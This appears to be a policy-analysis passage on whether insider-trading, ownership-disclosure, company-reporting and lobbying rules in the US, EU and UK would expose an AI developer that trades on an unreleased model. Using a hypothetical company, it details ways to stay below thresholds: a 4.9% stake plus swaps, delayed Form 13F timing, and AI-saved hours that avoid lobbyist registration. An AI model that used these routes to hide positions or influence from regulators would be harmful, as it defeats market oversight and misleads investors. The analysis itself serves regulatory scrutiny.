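EU law doesn't require a breach of duty. Under Article 8 of the Market Abuse Regulation, a person commits insider dealing by trading on inside information they possess. Article 7 defines inside information as precise, nonpublic information linked to an issuer of securities and likely to affect prices. Poelzig and Dittrich explain that the rule aims to put investors on an equal footing, so the trader's relationship with the source matters much less than in the United States.

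Insider trading is also easier to prove in one respect, because the law presumes that anyone who possesses inside information and trades in the relevant shares used that information. A company whose neural network made the trade may find this presumption almost impossible to rebut, because nobody can reconstruct why the network made it. An existing rule protects companies that take proper measures against insider trading by their staff. Poelzig and Dittrich propose extending this defence to firms that build strong safeguards into their systems.

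On this definition, an unreleased model's forecasts could be inside information, because they are nonpublic and may be precise and likely to move prices. But under Recital 28, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, research and estimates based on publicly available data should not in themselves count. Data is publicly available if people can lawfully obtain it, even if doing so is expensive. The UK's financial regulator gives the example of a train passenger who sees a factory on fire and tells his broker to sell shares in the factory's owner. His information is public because anyone on the train could have seen the fire.

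Poelzig and Dittrich argue that this treats investors equally because others can do their own research or pay skilled people to do it. That reasoning is weaker for an unreleased AI lead, because everyone could use the public data but no rival could buy access to the model used to analyze it. The recital still seems to protect the company, since its protection depends on where the data came from and not on whether others could match the analysis. But recitals only guide interpretation, and Poelzig and Dittrich would like this protection in the binding text.

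The company's own plans are more of a problem. Article 9 lets traders act on their own decision to buy or sell, because otherwise any purchase based on a private decision might be illegal. But a plan to release a product is neither a decision to trade nor research from public data. If the software firm in the earlier example had its shares listed in Frankfurt, information about the planned release could be precise, secret and important to the share price. It would also have to be sufficiently linked to the software firm, but the definition includes information that relates to an issuer indirectly. The company would therefore risk breaking EU law with a short sale that US law seems to allow, though a court could still decide that the link was too loose.

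### AI company staff and prediction markets

Staff at AI companies have got into trouble over prediction markets. Polymarket, one of the largest, records bets on a public blockchain without the bettors' names.

According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED, OpenAI dismissed an employee after an internal investigation found that the employee had misused confidential information on prediction markets. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the bets, and it isn't clear what prompted the investigation.

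The press reports also included an analysis by the financial data firm Unusual Whales, which identified 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets (accounts) on events connected to OpenAI. In one case, 13 new wallets bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its browser. Another new wallet made more than $16,000 by betting that Sam Altman would return as chief executive after his removal in November 2023. The report doesn't link these wallets to the dismissed employee. The browser bets look suspicious, but a search for well-timed bets after the event will also find some lucky ones. The 77 positions are hard to interpret without knowing how many ordinary bets Unusual Whales examined.

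On 27 May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York unsealed charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer. According to the office's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, Spagnuolo had access to an internal tool showing which people Google users had searched for most in 2025. Between 15 October and 4 December, he allegedly used a Polymarket account called AlphaRaccoon to risk $2,754,092 on Google's annual ranking before the company published it. He made about $1.2 million.

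The account bet most of its money on who would not top the list. Lee (2026), in *Google Engineer Peeked at Year in Search Then Monetized Inside Info*, quotes four of the bets from the criminal complaint. One was $613,587 on Pope Leo XIV not being the most-searched person, at a price that implied a 56% chance of winning. If successful, that bet returns $613,587 / 0.56, or about $1,096,000, for a profit of roughly $482,000. The same calculation gives about $310,000 more for the other three bets, two on Donald Trump and one on Bianca Censori. Together, the four bets account for around two-thirds of the total profit. Unlike the example company's 53% forecasts, these bets didn't have to be spread over thousands of trades.

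Several things seem to have exposed the account. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) notes that online communities had speculated that AlphaRaccoon was a Google insider, and that the username then disappeared from the account. Polymarket says it flagged the trader and worked with the authorities, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*. Prosecutors then relied heavily on the fact that the account placed bets shortly after Spagnuolo had looked at the internal data.

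Google told CBS News that the tool was available to all employees, but according to the complaint quoted in Mint's *The Google engineer accused of risking it all*, Google restricted the data to "only a limited number of employees". Either way, prosecutors say that the tool carried a "Google Confidential" banner and that Spagnuolo had certified that he understood the company's confidentiality policies. These facts support a duty to Google, which the misappropriation theory requires. To support the wire-fraud charge, prosecutors also allege that the search data was commercially valuable to Google.

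Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court on 2 September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), which quotes WIRED. One difficulty for prosecutors is that he lived in Switzerland and used Polymarket's international platform. Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* therefore describes the case as a test of how far US law extends abroad.

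Another question is whether these bets are swaps, because the CFTC relies on that classification to apply commodities law to them. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Prediction Markets’ Claim That Sports Event Contracts Are “Swaps”* reports that the Ninth Circuit held on 28 August that sports bets on prediction markets are not swaps, and that another appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in April. The Ninth Circuit's decision doesn't bind a court in New York, and it concerned sports bets, not bets on search rankings. The wire-fraud charge would survive even if the New York court followed the decision, because wire fraud doesn't require a swap.

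The fraud charges against Spagnuolo depend on Google being the victim. If Google had approved the bets and kept the winnings, it would have been hard to argue that anyone had misappropriated its information, though Polymarket says it bans insider trading. The public ledger would still have shown an account winning large bets on Google's rankings, and people online might still have guessed why. But Google helped the authorities investigate its employee, whereas a company that had placed the bets itself would have had little reason to volunteer its access logs.

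## Reports of shareholdings, trading positions and company results

Large investors have to file certain reports based on the size of their positions, regardless of how they chose them or whether anyone suspects wrongdoing. With $4 billion to invest, the example company would have to file a report with the SEC within weeks of its first trade. But the first public report might not be due until February 2028, more than 13 months after that trade.

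### Six reports on investors

These are the main US reports as they stand in late 2026.

| Report | Trigger | What it contains | Who reads it | Reporting lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 13D | More than 5% of a listed company's voting shares | Owner, size and purpose of the stake, source of the money, related contracts such as swaps | Public | Five business days |
| Schedule 13G | The same, for passive investors and many institutions | Owner and size of the stake | Public | Five business days for passive investors, 45 days after the quarter for most institutions |
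| Form 13F | $100 million of US-listed shares and similar securities at the end of any month | Holdings on the last day of the quarter | Public | 45 days after the quarter, but up to 13 and a half months for a first report |
| Form 13H | Trades of $20 million or two million shares in a day, or ten times as much in a month | Owner, affiliates and brokers, but no positions | SEC | About ten days |
| Form SHO | Short position above $10 million or 2.5% of a company's shares | Short position and daily changes | SEC, which will publish totals without names | 14 days after the month, starting in February 2028 |
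| Form PF | $150 million in private funds run by an SEC-registered adviser | Size, borrowing and exposures of the funds | Regulators | Quarterly or yearly, depending on size |

In a rule published in the Federal Register (2023), the SEC cut the deadline for filing a Schedule 13D from ten days to five business days and shortened the deadlines for Schedule 13G. The SEC has also become stricter about who may use Schedule 13G, the simpler of the two forms. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes staff guidance from February 2025 and an SEC report from October 2026, both warning that investors who press a company to change its policies may no longer count as passive. Form 13F has changed little, and the SEC asked in September 2025 to continue using it, according to PRIA's *SEC Modernizes Form 13F for Billion-Dollar Stock Portfolio Disclosures* (2025).

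Form SHO is not yet in use. The SEC adopted it in October 2023, but the first filings are now due on 14 February 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *Short Sale Reporting on Form SHO* (2025). The securities-law blog freewritings.law links the latest delay to a Fifth Circuit decision of August 2025, which sent the rule back to the SEC to assess its combined economic effect with a related rule on share lending. Form PF is in use, but the SEC and the CFTC have repeatedly postponed a set of 2024 amendments to it, most recently to 1 July 2027, according to Deloitte's *SEC Chairman Announces Further Extension of Compliance Date*. In April 2026 they also proposed raising its filing threshold from $150 million to $1 billion. Morgan Lewis' *SEC and CFTC Propose Amendments to Form PF to Reduce Reporting Burdens* (2026) reports the SEC's estimate that about half of the advisers would stop filing, while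 the form would still cover over 90% of the assets.

### The example company's filings in 2027

The first filing would be Form 13H, the large-trader registration. The company would probably pass the threshold in its first week and have to file about ten days later, so the SEC would have the form by late January.

The company wouldn't file Form PF. Latham & Watkins say the form is required of certain SEC-registered advisers to private funds, and a subsidiary that invests only its parent's money has no fund and no clients. The company also wouldn't file Form SHO in 2027, so if it shorted the software firm's shares in January, ahead of its own product release, the SEC would get no report of the position, however large. In the EU, an investor whose net short position reaches 0.5% of a company's shares must publish it, under its own name, by the next trading day.

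That leaves Form 13F. The $100 million test applies on the last trading day of each month, so the company would first meet it on Friday 29 January 2027. The rule then requires a report within 45 days of the end of that calendar year, followed by quarterly reports. The first one is therefore due on Monday 14 February 2028, which is 406 days after the company's first trade and almost ten times as long as Anthropic used Mythos before publishing its system card. (If the company had started a week earlier and held $100 million of shares on 31 December 2026, its first report would have been due in mid-February 2027.)

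Dividing the money among fifty subsidiaries with $80 million each wouldn't avoid the reporting duty, because a parent has to count the holdings of companies it controls. But the report lists only shares and some options and convertible bonds held on 31 December 2027. It leaves out short sales, swaps and everything the company bought and sold earlier in the year. A model that holds each share for two days would have replaced its portfolio more than a hundred times by then. The report would show that an AI developer has an investment arm with a few billion dollars in shares, which is unusual but not obviously a sign of an unreleased AI lead.

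### The 4.9% stake and the swaps

The company's 4.9% holding in one listed firm is a different sort of position because it could give the company some influence over how the firm is run. Schedule 13D is meant to warn other shareholders about such stakes. Anyone who acquires beneficial ownership of more than 5% of a voting class must file it unless they qualify for Schedule 13G, according to National Law Review's *Updated Filing Deadlines for Schedules 13D and 13G* (2025). The company's stake is below that threshold, so it files neither schedule.

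The swaps on a further 6% normally don't count towards the 5%. Beneficial ownership in this rule means the power to vote a share or decide whether to sell it, and a cash-settled swap gives neither. Under the SEC's 2023 guidance, the holder of a cash-settled derivative may still count as a beneficial owner if the contract gives it voting or selling power in practice, if it can acquire the shares within 60 days, or if it uses the contract as part of a plan to evade the reporting rules.

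The evasion exception could apply to a company that stops at 4.9% and takes the rest in swaps, but evasion is hard to prove and the courts haven't settled how far the exception reaches. In 2008 a federal judge in New York ruled that TCI, a hedge fund, had used swaps on the railway company CSX partly to avoid disclosure, and treated TCI as the owner of the CSX shares its banks held to hedge those swaps. The appeals judges couldn't agree on that question and decided the case without answering it. If the example company wants only the profits and never contacts the firm's management, it has a decent argument that it isn't evading anything.

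If the company bought another 0.2%, its reporting duties would depend on what it planned to do with the stake. If it wanted to influence management, it would have to file a Schedule 13D within five business days and disclose its swaps, which would make its full exposure of 11.1% public. As a passive investor, it could instead file a Schedule 13G, which doesn't require disclosure of swaps, and report only 5.1%.

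If one bank sold the company swaps on the full 6% and hedged by buying the same number of shares, the bank would own more than 5% and would have to file a Schedule 13G by mid-May. The filing would be in the bank's name and wouldn't mention the company. If the company instead bought swaps on 3% from each of two banks, neither bank's hedge alone would exceed the threshold.

Under UK rules, the 10.9% exposure that US law lets the example company keep private would have become public within days. The UK counts cash-settled swaps together with shares, and the first threshold for a British listed company is 3%. The example company would have had to notify the firm within two trading days of passing 3%, and again at each further whole percentage point, and the firm would have had to publish each notice. EU law also counts such swaps, with a first threshold of 5%, or lower in some countries.

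### Archegos and the swap rule the SEC abandoned

Archegos Capital Management showed how large a hidden swap position can get. It was a family office that invested Bill Hwang's own fortune. Because it was a family office with no outside clients, it didn't have to register as an investment adviser or file Form PF. By March 2021, according to the SEC, it had about $36 billion of its own money and $160 billion of exposure, much of it to a handful of companies, including the broadcaster ViacomCBS.

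Hwang got most of this exposure through total return swaps with several banks. Archegos put down a fraction of each position's value as security, and the banks typically bought the shares to hedge themselves. Public filings could therefore show the banks as large holders of those shares, but not who would gain or lose when the price moved. Each bank could see only its own contracts with Archegos and had to rely on what Archegos told it about the rest, and prosecutors said that Archegos lied. When ViacomCBS's share price fell in late March, Archegos couldn't meet the banks' demands for more security. The banks sold the shares they held and together lost more than $10 billion. In July 2024 a jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation.

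Archegos is good evidence that an investor can hide a position far larger than the example company's from the public, the banks and other traders. But the position came to light only because it lost money. A company with good forecasts and no borrowing would be much less likely to face a demand it couldn't pay.

In December 2021 the SEC proposed a rule to close this gap. Anyone whose swaps covered more than 5% of a company's shares, or more than $300 million worth, would have had to file a public report by the end of the next business day. An investor whose swaps alone passed 2.5% would have had to count any shares it owned toward the 5%. The example company's position would have been well above the reporting threshold.

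Many investors objected that competitors would copy their positions or trade against them before they had finished buying. That is a real drawback, because investors who can't profit from research have less reason to do it. Supporters replied that a bank can't judge the risk of lending to a client whose other debts it can't see. But reporting to regulators and banks alone could solve that problem, so this is a weaker argument for publishing names. The SEC reopened the consultation in 2023 and withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. The repositories that collect swap reports still publish the trades without naming the parties.

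### The price of a late filing

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter shares in 2022 shows what can happen when an investor does pass 5% and misses the filing deadline. The Daily Record's *Elon Musk settles SEC lawsuit over Twitter disclosures; $1.5M fine imposed* (2026) reports that Musk's trust crossed the threshold in mid-March and that he filed on 4 April, 11 days late under the old ten-day rule. In the meantime, he had bought more than $500 million of shares from people who didn't know about his stake. Twitter's shares rose 27% on the day he filed, and the SEC (2025) alleged in its lawsuit that the delay saved him at least $150 million.

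According to the SEC's *Elon Musk and Elon Musk Revocable Trust Dated July 22, 2003* (2026), the trust agreed in May to pay $1.5 million, or 1% of the alleged savings, without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC agreed to drop its claims against Musk personally if the court approved. Musk doesn't have to give up the alleged savings. His lawyer said that in December 2024 the SEC had asked for more than $200 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million Over SEC Twitter Stake Case* (2026).

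The judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, approved the settlement in July despite what she called red flags (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge approves Musk’s $1.5m SEC Twitter settlement despite ‘red flags’*). She wrote that Musk had allegedly ignored his duty to file "at the expense of other investors" (Fortune, 2026). She also thought comparing the penalty with those in other cases was of limited use, because few late filers had gained so much.

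Most penalties are smaller still. In September 2024 the SEC fined 23 companies and individuals for late ownership reports, and none paid more than $750,000. If the example company expected to gain $150 million from another 11 days of secrecy, fines of this size wouldn't deter it, though the risk of reputational damage or of lawsuits from the people who sold it their shares might. A late filing eventually becomes public, but the company can lawfully keep its 4.9% stake and swaps out of these schedules indefinitely.

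### Why a private developer publishes no accounts

Most of these reports describe a company's positions in other firms. The company's own accounts could show its results, including any trading profits, but a private company in the United States usually doesn't have to publish its accounts.

Federal law requires regular public reports from companies that list their shares or sell them to the public, and from some others with many shareholders. A company with more than $10 million in assets must register with the SEC once a class of its shares has 2,000 holders, or 500 holders who aren't accredited investors (mostly people with a high income or substantial wealth). Until 2012 the limit was 500 holders of any kind, and that limit helped push Google and Facebook towards listing.

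A large developer can stay under the present shareholder limit for a long time because employees who received their shares as pay generally don't count, and an investment fund usually counts as one holder even if thousands of people have money in it. When the company raises money privately, it may have to file a short notice called Form D, which gives the amount raised but not the company's financial results.

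In the United Kingdom, private companies have to file annual accounts with a public register, normally within nine months of the end of their financial year. A British developer whose financial year is the calendar year would therefore have until September 2028 to file accounts that include an unusual trading profit from January 2027. That is too late to warn anyone, but a private American company would publish even less.

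### Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's delay

Anthropic was a private company until 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on Nasdaq. It raised $81.3 billion, the most of any initial public offering (IPO), according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). SpaceX had listed in June. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, describes it as pitching itself to investors as an AI-focused space company.

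The listing made a lot of information public, though not immediately. Anthropic announced its confidential draft registration statement on 1 June and published the registration statement, called an S-1, on 26 October. The S-1 gave investors their first detailed look at Anthropic's audited finances. Between those dates, SEC staff could read the draft but the public couldn't. International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* notes that a company need only publish the document 15 days before it starts marketing the shares.

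OpenAI also filed a confidential draft in June. A confidential filing lets a company prepare for a listing without releasing its financial statements or risk disclosures, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC*. OpenAI said some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company". It didn't say what they were, and there are many ordinary reasons to avoid quarterly scrutiny while spending heavily. OpenAI has since delayed its IPO and is seeking $30 billion from private investors, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic files for IPO, plans Nasdaq listing under ticker ANT* (2026). The example company's legal position is therefore closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's.

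### Why a listed company can stay silent

If the example company were also publicly listed, it would have to file annual and quarterly reports, as well as a Form 8-K within four business days of certain events. These events include signing a major contract outside the ordinary course of business, replacing the auditor and suffering a serious cyberattack, but not building a much better AI system.

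US law has no general rule that a listed company must reveal every fact investors would consider important. The Supreme Court confirmed this for private fraud claims in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored a high-sulphur fuel oil, and the United Nations' shipping agency had adopted a sulphur limit that would sharply reduce demand for it. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its reports. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its shares fell 41%. Moab, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5, arguing that SEC rules had required Macquarie to discuss known trends likely to affect its business.

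The Court ruled unanimously that a "pure omission" isn't enough for such a claim. Rule 10b-5(b) covers false statements and half-truths, which mislead because they leave something out. In the opinion's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert, but not if he says nothing. An investor therefore has to identify a statement that the omission made misleading.

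Macquarie's silence could still have broken the rule on known trends, which the SEC can enforce itself. Omitting facts from a registration statement like Anthropic's S-1 is riskier, because a separate law lets investors sue over required facts that the company left out. But a company could argue that an unreleased model isn't yet a known trend in its business, particularly if it hasn't decided whether to sell the model. That argument would be much harder to make if the model were already producing a large share of profits.

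In the EU, by contrast, a listed company must publish inside information that directly concerns it as soon as possible, and a big technical advance could qualify. The company may delay if publication would harm its legitimate interests, as long as it keeps the information confidential and the delay doesn't mislead the public. Protecting a lead over competitors might well count as a legitimate interest, so the company could keep the advance secret for some time.

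### What the accounts could show by inference

Anthropic's S-1 has about 94 pages of risk factors. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes a warning that the company's models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". According to Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public*, the company also expects AI that surpasses top human experts to become widely available within a few years. These passages show what Anthropic expects, but a company could write them whether or not it already had such a system.

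Risk factors become more useful once a risk has happened, because a company may mislead investors by still calling it hypothetical. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Facebook for describing the misuse of user data as a possibility when it already knew of a case. By the same reasoning, a listed developer that warned it "might" one day withhold its best model, while already withholding it, could be telling a half-truth. Its lawyers would probably advise it either to disclose the model or to drop the sentence. Analysts could watch for warnings that disappear from one year to the next, though lawyers also delete sentences for routine reasons.

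Trading profits might be easier to find. Suppose the example company were listed and had as much cash and short-term investments as Anthropic had at the end of September, $131.8 billion. Its $4 billion trading pot would be 3% of the total. With a Sharpe ratio of 4 and a volatility of 5%, the pot would earn 20% a year above the safe rate, or $800 million. At 4% interest, the whole $131.8 billion would earn about $5.3 billion, so the trading would raise investment income by around 15%. A careful analyst could spot the difference, especially as companies have to report gains on shares separately from interest. But the accounts wouldn't show how the company made the gains, which could be mistaken for a lucky investment in a rising market.

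Accounting rules also require a company to report separate results for any business segment that makes up 10% or more of its revenue, profit or assets. A trading arm that earned $800 million could meet the profit test at a developer whose main business roughly breaks even. The company might argue that the trading arm is just its treasury department investing spare cash, which wouldn't normally be a segment.

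Spending on computing is another clue, because a company that kept its best system for internal use would need a lot of computing power that brought in no revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure and took in $16.3 billion. That is about 55 cents of spending for each dollar of revenue, down from nearly two dollars a year earlier. The drop suggests that Anthropic was selling much more of what it built, though fast-growing sales could also hide an increase in internal use. To check for such an increase, an outsider would need to know how much computing went to research and how much to customers.

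An accounting rule that takes effect with annual reports for 2027 may help a little. It requires listed companies to show how much of each main expense line, including research, was spent on employees' pay. If AI were replacing researchers, pay might fall as a share of research costs, but it would also fall if the company bought more chips.

Shareholders could ask for more detail, mainly through an SEC rule that lets them put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. They could, for instance, propose that the company report on how it uses its own AI. They may soon lose this option, since A&O Shearman reports that the SEC proposed abolishing the rule in September 2026. At Anthropic such a vote would have little force anyway, because the co-founders control 50.1% of the votes.

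### The proposal to end compulsory quarterly reports

On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting listed companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S, alongside the annual report. For a large company, results that include a trade on 4 January 2027 would be due by 9 August instead of 10 May, which would lengthen the maximum lag between trade and report from 126 days to 217. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposed Rules Could Decrease Reporting Requirements For Public Companies* (2026), the events that require a Form 8-K would stay the same.

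SEC chairman Paul Atkins argues in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* (2026) that companies and their investors should decide how often to report. He hopes that allowing semiannual reports will encourage more companies to go public. Mondaq's *Semiannual Reporting* counts more than 63,000 individual letters to the SEC about the proposal, about 99% of them opposed, although many followed a template. The proposal was still pending in late November, and A&O Shearman expects final versions of some of the SEC's pending rules in early 2027.

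The effect may be smaller than the argument suggests. Mondaq's *SEC Semiannual Reporting Proposal Would Give Issuers Flexibility* cites a KPMG survey of 156 finance executives, in which only 3% said their companies would stop giving quarterly updates altogether. But the survey covers ordinary companies, which publish results to keep investors interested. A developer with a secret source of profit would have more reason than most to stop.

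## Lobbying and foreign-agent registration

The example company could also use its system to influence Congress and federal agencies. Companies that lobby the US government usually have to file public reports every three months, so its lobbying would probably be easier to see than its swaps. But the law measures lobbying by the hours and money spent on it, and a very capable AI system would reduce both.

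### Who has to register

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a lobbying contact is a communication made on a client's behalf to a covered official about federal laws, rules, policies, contracts or appointments. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president, White House staff and senior political appointees elsewhere in government. Most career civil servants aren't covered.

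Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a company that lobbies with its own staff must register if it meets two conditions.

1. At least one employee is a lobbyist. This means that the employee's paid work includes more than one lobbying contact, and that lobbying takes up at least 20% of their working time for that client over any three months. Time spent on research and planning for contacts counts.
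2. The company spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter.

For a hired lobbying firm, the second threshold is $3,500 of income from the client in a quarter.

The company must register within 45 days of hiring or assigning someone to make more than one contact, or of that person's second contact, whichever comes first. If the example company assigned an employee on 4 January 2027, it would have to register by mid-February. Its first quarterly report would be due on 20 April, up to 106 days after the lobbying it describes. This schedule is too slow for a lead as short as Anthropic's six weeks with Mythos, but fast enough for one as long as OpenAI's six months with GPT-4.

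The company and each of its lobbyists must also file a contribution report twice a year. It lists certain political donations, which also appear in campaign-finance reports, and payments for events that honour officials. The first report would be due on 30 July.

### The 20% test when AI does the preparation

Suppose an employee works 480 hours in a quarter and spends 100 of them on lobbying, 20 in meetings with officials and 80 preparing for them. Lobbying takes up 20.8% of her time (100/480), so she is a lobbyist. If the company's AI system saves her 40 hours of preparation, and she spends that time on other work for the company, lobbying falls to 12.5% of her time (60/480) and she is no longer a lobbyist. She still attends the same meetings, and she may be better prepared for them.

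The threshold in this example is 96 hours, so the system only needs to take over slightly more than four hours of her work. A commercially available model could probably do that. An unreleased one might let the company do much more lobbying before anyone reached 20%.

The AI system's hours don't count, because the Act defines a lobbyist as an individual. If the system emailed a Senate office on the company's behalf, the email would presumably be a lobbying contact, since electronic messages count. A court might attribute the email to the employee who gave the instruction, but that would add only minutes to her lobbying time.

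If five employees each spent 60 hours on lobbying, at $150 an hour, the company would spend $45,000 in the quarter. That is almost three times the spending threshold, but the company still wouldn't have to register, because none of the five counts as a lobbyist. Companies could divide up work this way before AI. The guidance gives the example of a law firm where one lawyer contacts officials for a client but spends only 15% of her time for that client on lobbying, and another spends 25% but contacts nobody. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm doesn't have to register for that client, however much it earns from the work.

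The 20% loophole is most useful to a company that hasn't yet registered, because a developer that already has registered lobbyists can't easily stop reporting. The 20% test decides who must register, not what a registered company must report. Once registered, a company must file every quarter until it ends its registration, which it can normally do only when its in-house lobbying has stopped and it doesn't expect to resume. It can remove the names of employees who fall below 20%, but it must still include the cost of their lobbying in its total.

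### What a quarterly report contains

A quarterly report lists the company's lobbyists, the issues they worked on, and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. It also gives the company's total lobbying spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000. According to the guidance, a bill number isn't enough to describe an issue, because a reader should be able to understand the issue from the report alone.

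The report doesn't include the officials' names, the meeting dates, the lobbyists' arguments or a breakdown of spending by issue. It also doesn't show where the lobbyists got their analysis, so a briefing from an unreleased model would leave the same record as one from a law firm. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that listing an issue doesn't show whether a company supports or opposes each part of a proposal.

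The blogger cainhillier's *Feeling the Elephant* describes a typical lobbying report from late 2024, covering work for which Microsoft paid a firm $60,000. One entry lists AI together with cloud computing, supply-chain security, privacy and government surveillance, so a reader can't tell how much of the lobbyists' time went to AI.

The spending total could also be misleading, because a company with a better system might report less money for more lobbying. Suppose it wanted a separate briefing for each of the 535 voting members of Congress. If each briefing took a person five hours at $150 an hour, they would cost about $401,000 in total. If the system could write them for a few thousand dollars of computing, the company would report spending almost $400,000 less for the same briefings.

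Some European rules rely on officials to report their meetings with lobbyists. Members of the European Commission and its senior officials publish theirs, and the UK government publishes lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. Britain's register of lobbyists covers only consultants, so the example company wouldn't have to join it, but the lists would name the company if it met a minister. Using AI to save staff time wouldn't help a company avoid this disclosure, because the meeting itself triggers it. However, the lists would reveal little about what the two sides discussed.

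### What the filings show about AI companies

AI companies' lobbying reports for July to September 2026 show record spending. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. These total $5.79 million, while the $7.5 million in the headline comes from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

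Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, but those wouldn't change the sum of the three published figures. The gap may come from double counting. A company's own total already includes what it pays outside lobbying firms, so adding those firms' reports would count the same money twice.

The companies are harder to compare because they use different accounting methods. Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law, which includes state lobbying and campaigns aimed at the public but covers fewer federal officials than the Lobbying Disclosure Act definition used by OpenAI and Anthropic.

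Infobae's year-to-date figures for Nvidia also look doubtful. It reports $6.04 million for the first nine months and growth of 53.5% between the second and third quarters, which would put the first quarter at about $2.5 million. But according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), citing The Verge, Nvidia had never spent more than $2 million in a quarter before the third quarter.

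These sums are modest for the industry. UA.News reports that Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, and Meta reported about $24 million for 2024.

Anthropic began using Mythos internally in February 2026, so its lobbying reports offer a rough test of whether such reports could reveal an unreleased lead. According to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first half of the year, almost three times as much as a year earlier. But OpenAI's spending also almost doubled, to $2.22 million, and both companies had other obvious reasons to lobby. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) mentions disputes over data centres and over federal rules for releasing new models, after the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable. An outsider couldn't have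 inferred from the spending that Anthropic had Mythos. The report for January to March also wasn't due until late April, about two weeks after Anthropic published the Mythos system card.

The issues listed in the reports are more informative, but companies with very different systems often list the same ones. In the third quarter, OpenAI listed cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and oversight of AI safety, according to UA.News. A company hiding a dangerous model would have reason to lobby on both, but so would any other large developer.

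Counting a company's lobbyists isn't much help either, because the size of its lobbying team seems to have little to do with how good its AI is. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles at least once in 2025. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Meta had 55 of them and Nvidia 28. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the 31 organisations with the most, but Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, was fourth with 51.

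These counts come from searching the reports for particular words, which can miss relevant lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady note that a company lobbying about data centres might write only "energy infrastructure". Estimates of spending on AI lobbying, however, can be too high. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) found that lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related issues in the first three quarters of 2025. But firms don't have to divide their income by issue, so some of that money paid for other work.

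### How well lobbyists comply

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checks a random sample of lobbying reports every year. For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), GAO interviewed lobbyists about 101 quarterly reports and asked for supporting documents. It estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94% of reports. About 22% of reports may not have properly disclosed a lobbyist's previous government job, and 7% of contribution reports left out at least one donation.

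Most registered lobbyists therefore seem to report their spending accurately. But the GAO isn't required to look for people who never registered, or to check whether the reports cover all the lobbying. If the example company wrongly decided that none of its staff reached the 20% threshold, the GAO would have no report from the company to sample.

Enforcement also begins with people who have already registered. The House and Senate refer those who miss reports to the US Attorney's Office in Washington, which received 12,391 such referrals for the filing years 2016 to 2025. By December 2025, about 46% of them had led to the missing report being filed. The office told the GAO that it took no civil or criminal action against lobbyists in 2025. The maximum civil fine is $200,000, and a person who breaks the law "knowingly and corruptly" can go to prison for up to five years.

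### Influence that needs no lobbying report

The largest gap in the Act is probably advertising. A company can spend heavily on messages to the public, including those that ask people to call their representatives, without making a lobbying contact. In November 2025, the industry-backed group Build American AI announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal AI law that would override state laws (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That is more than Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together reported for lobbying in the third quarter of 2026.

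A company can also fund research that influences officials without having to report it as lobbying, because published work doesn't count as a lobbying contact. A registered company must report the cost of research it intends to use in its own lobbying, but that rule probably doesn't cover a general grant to a think tank.

A former senator can similarly give the company strategic advice on whom to approach and what to say without becoming a lobbyist, as long as he doesn't contact the officials himself. If the company is registered, his fee counts towards the lobbying total it reports, but his name doesn't appear in the report.

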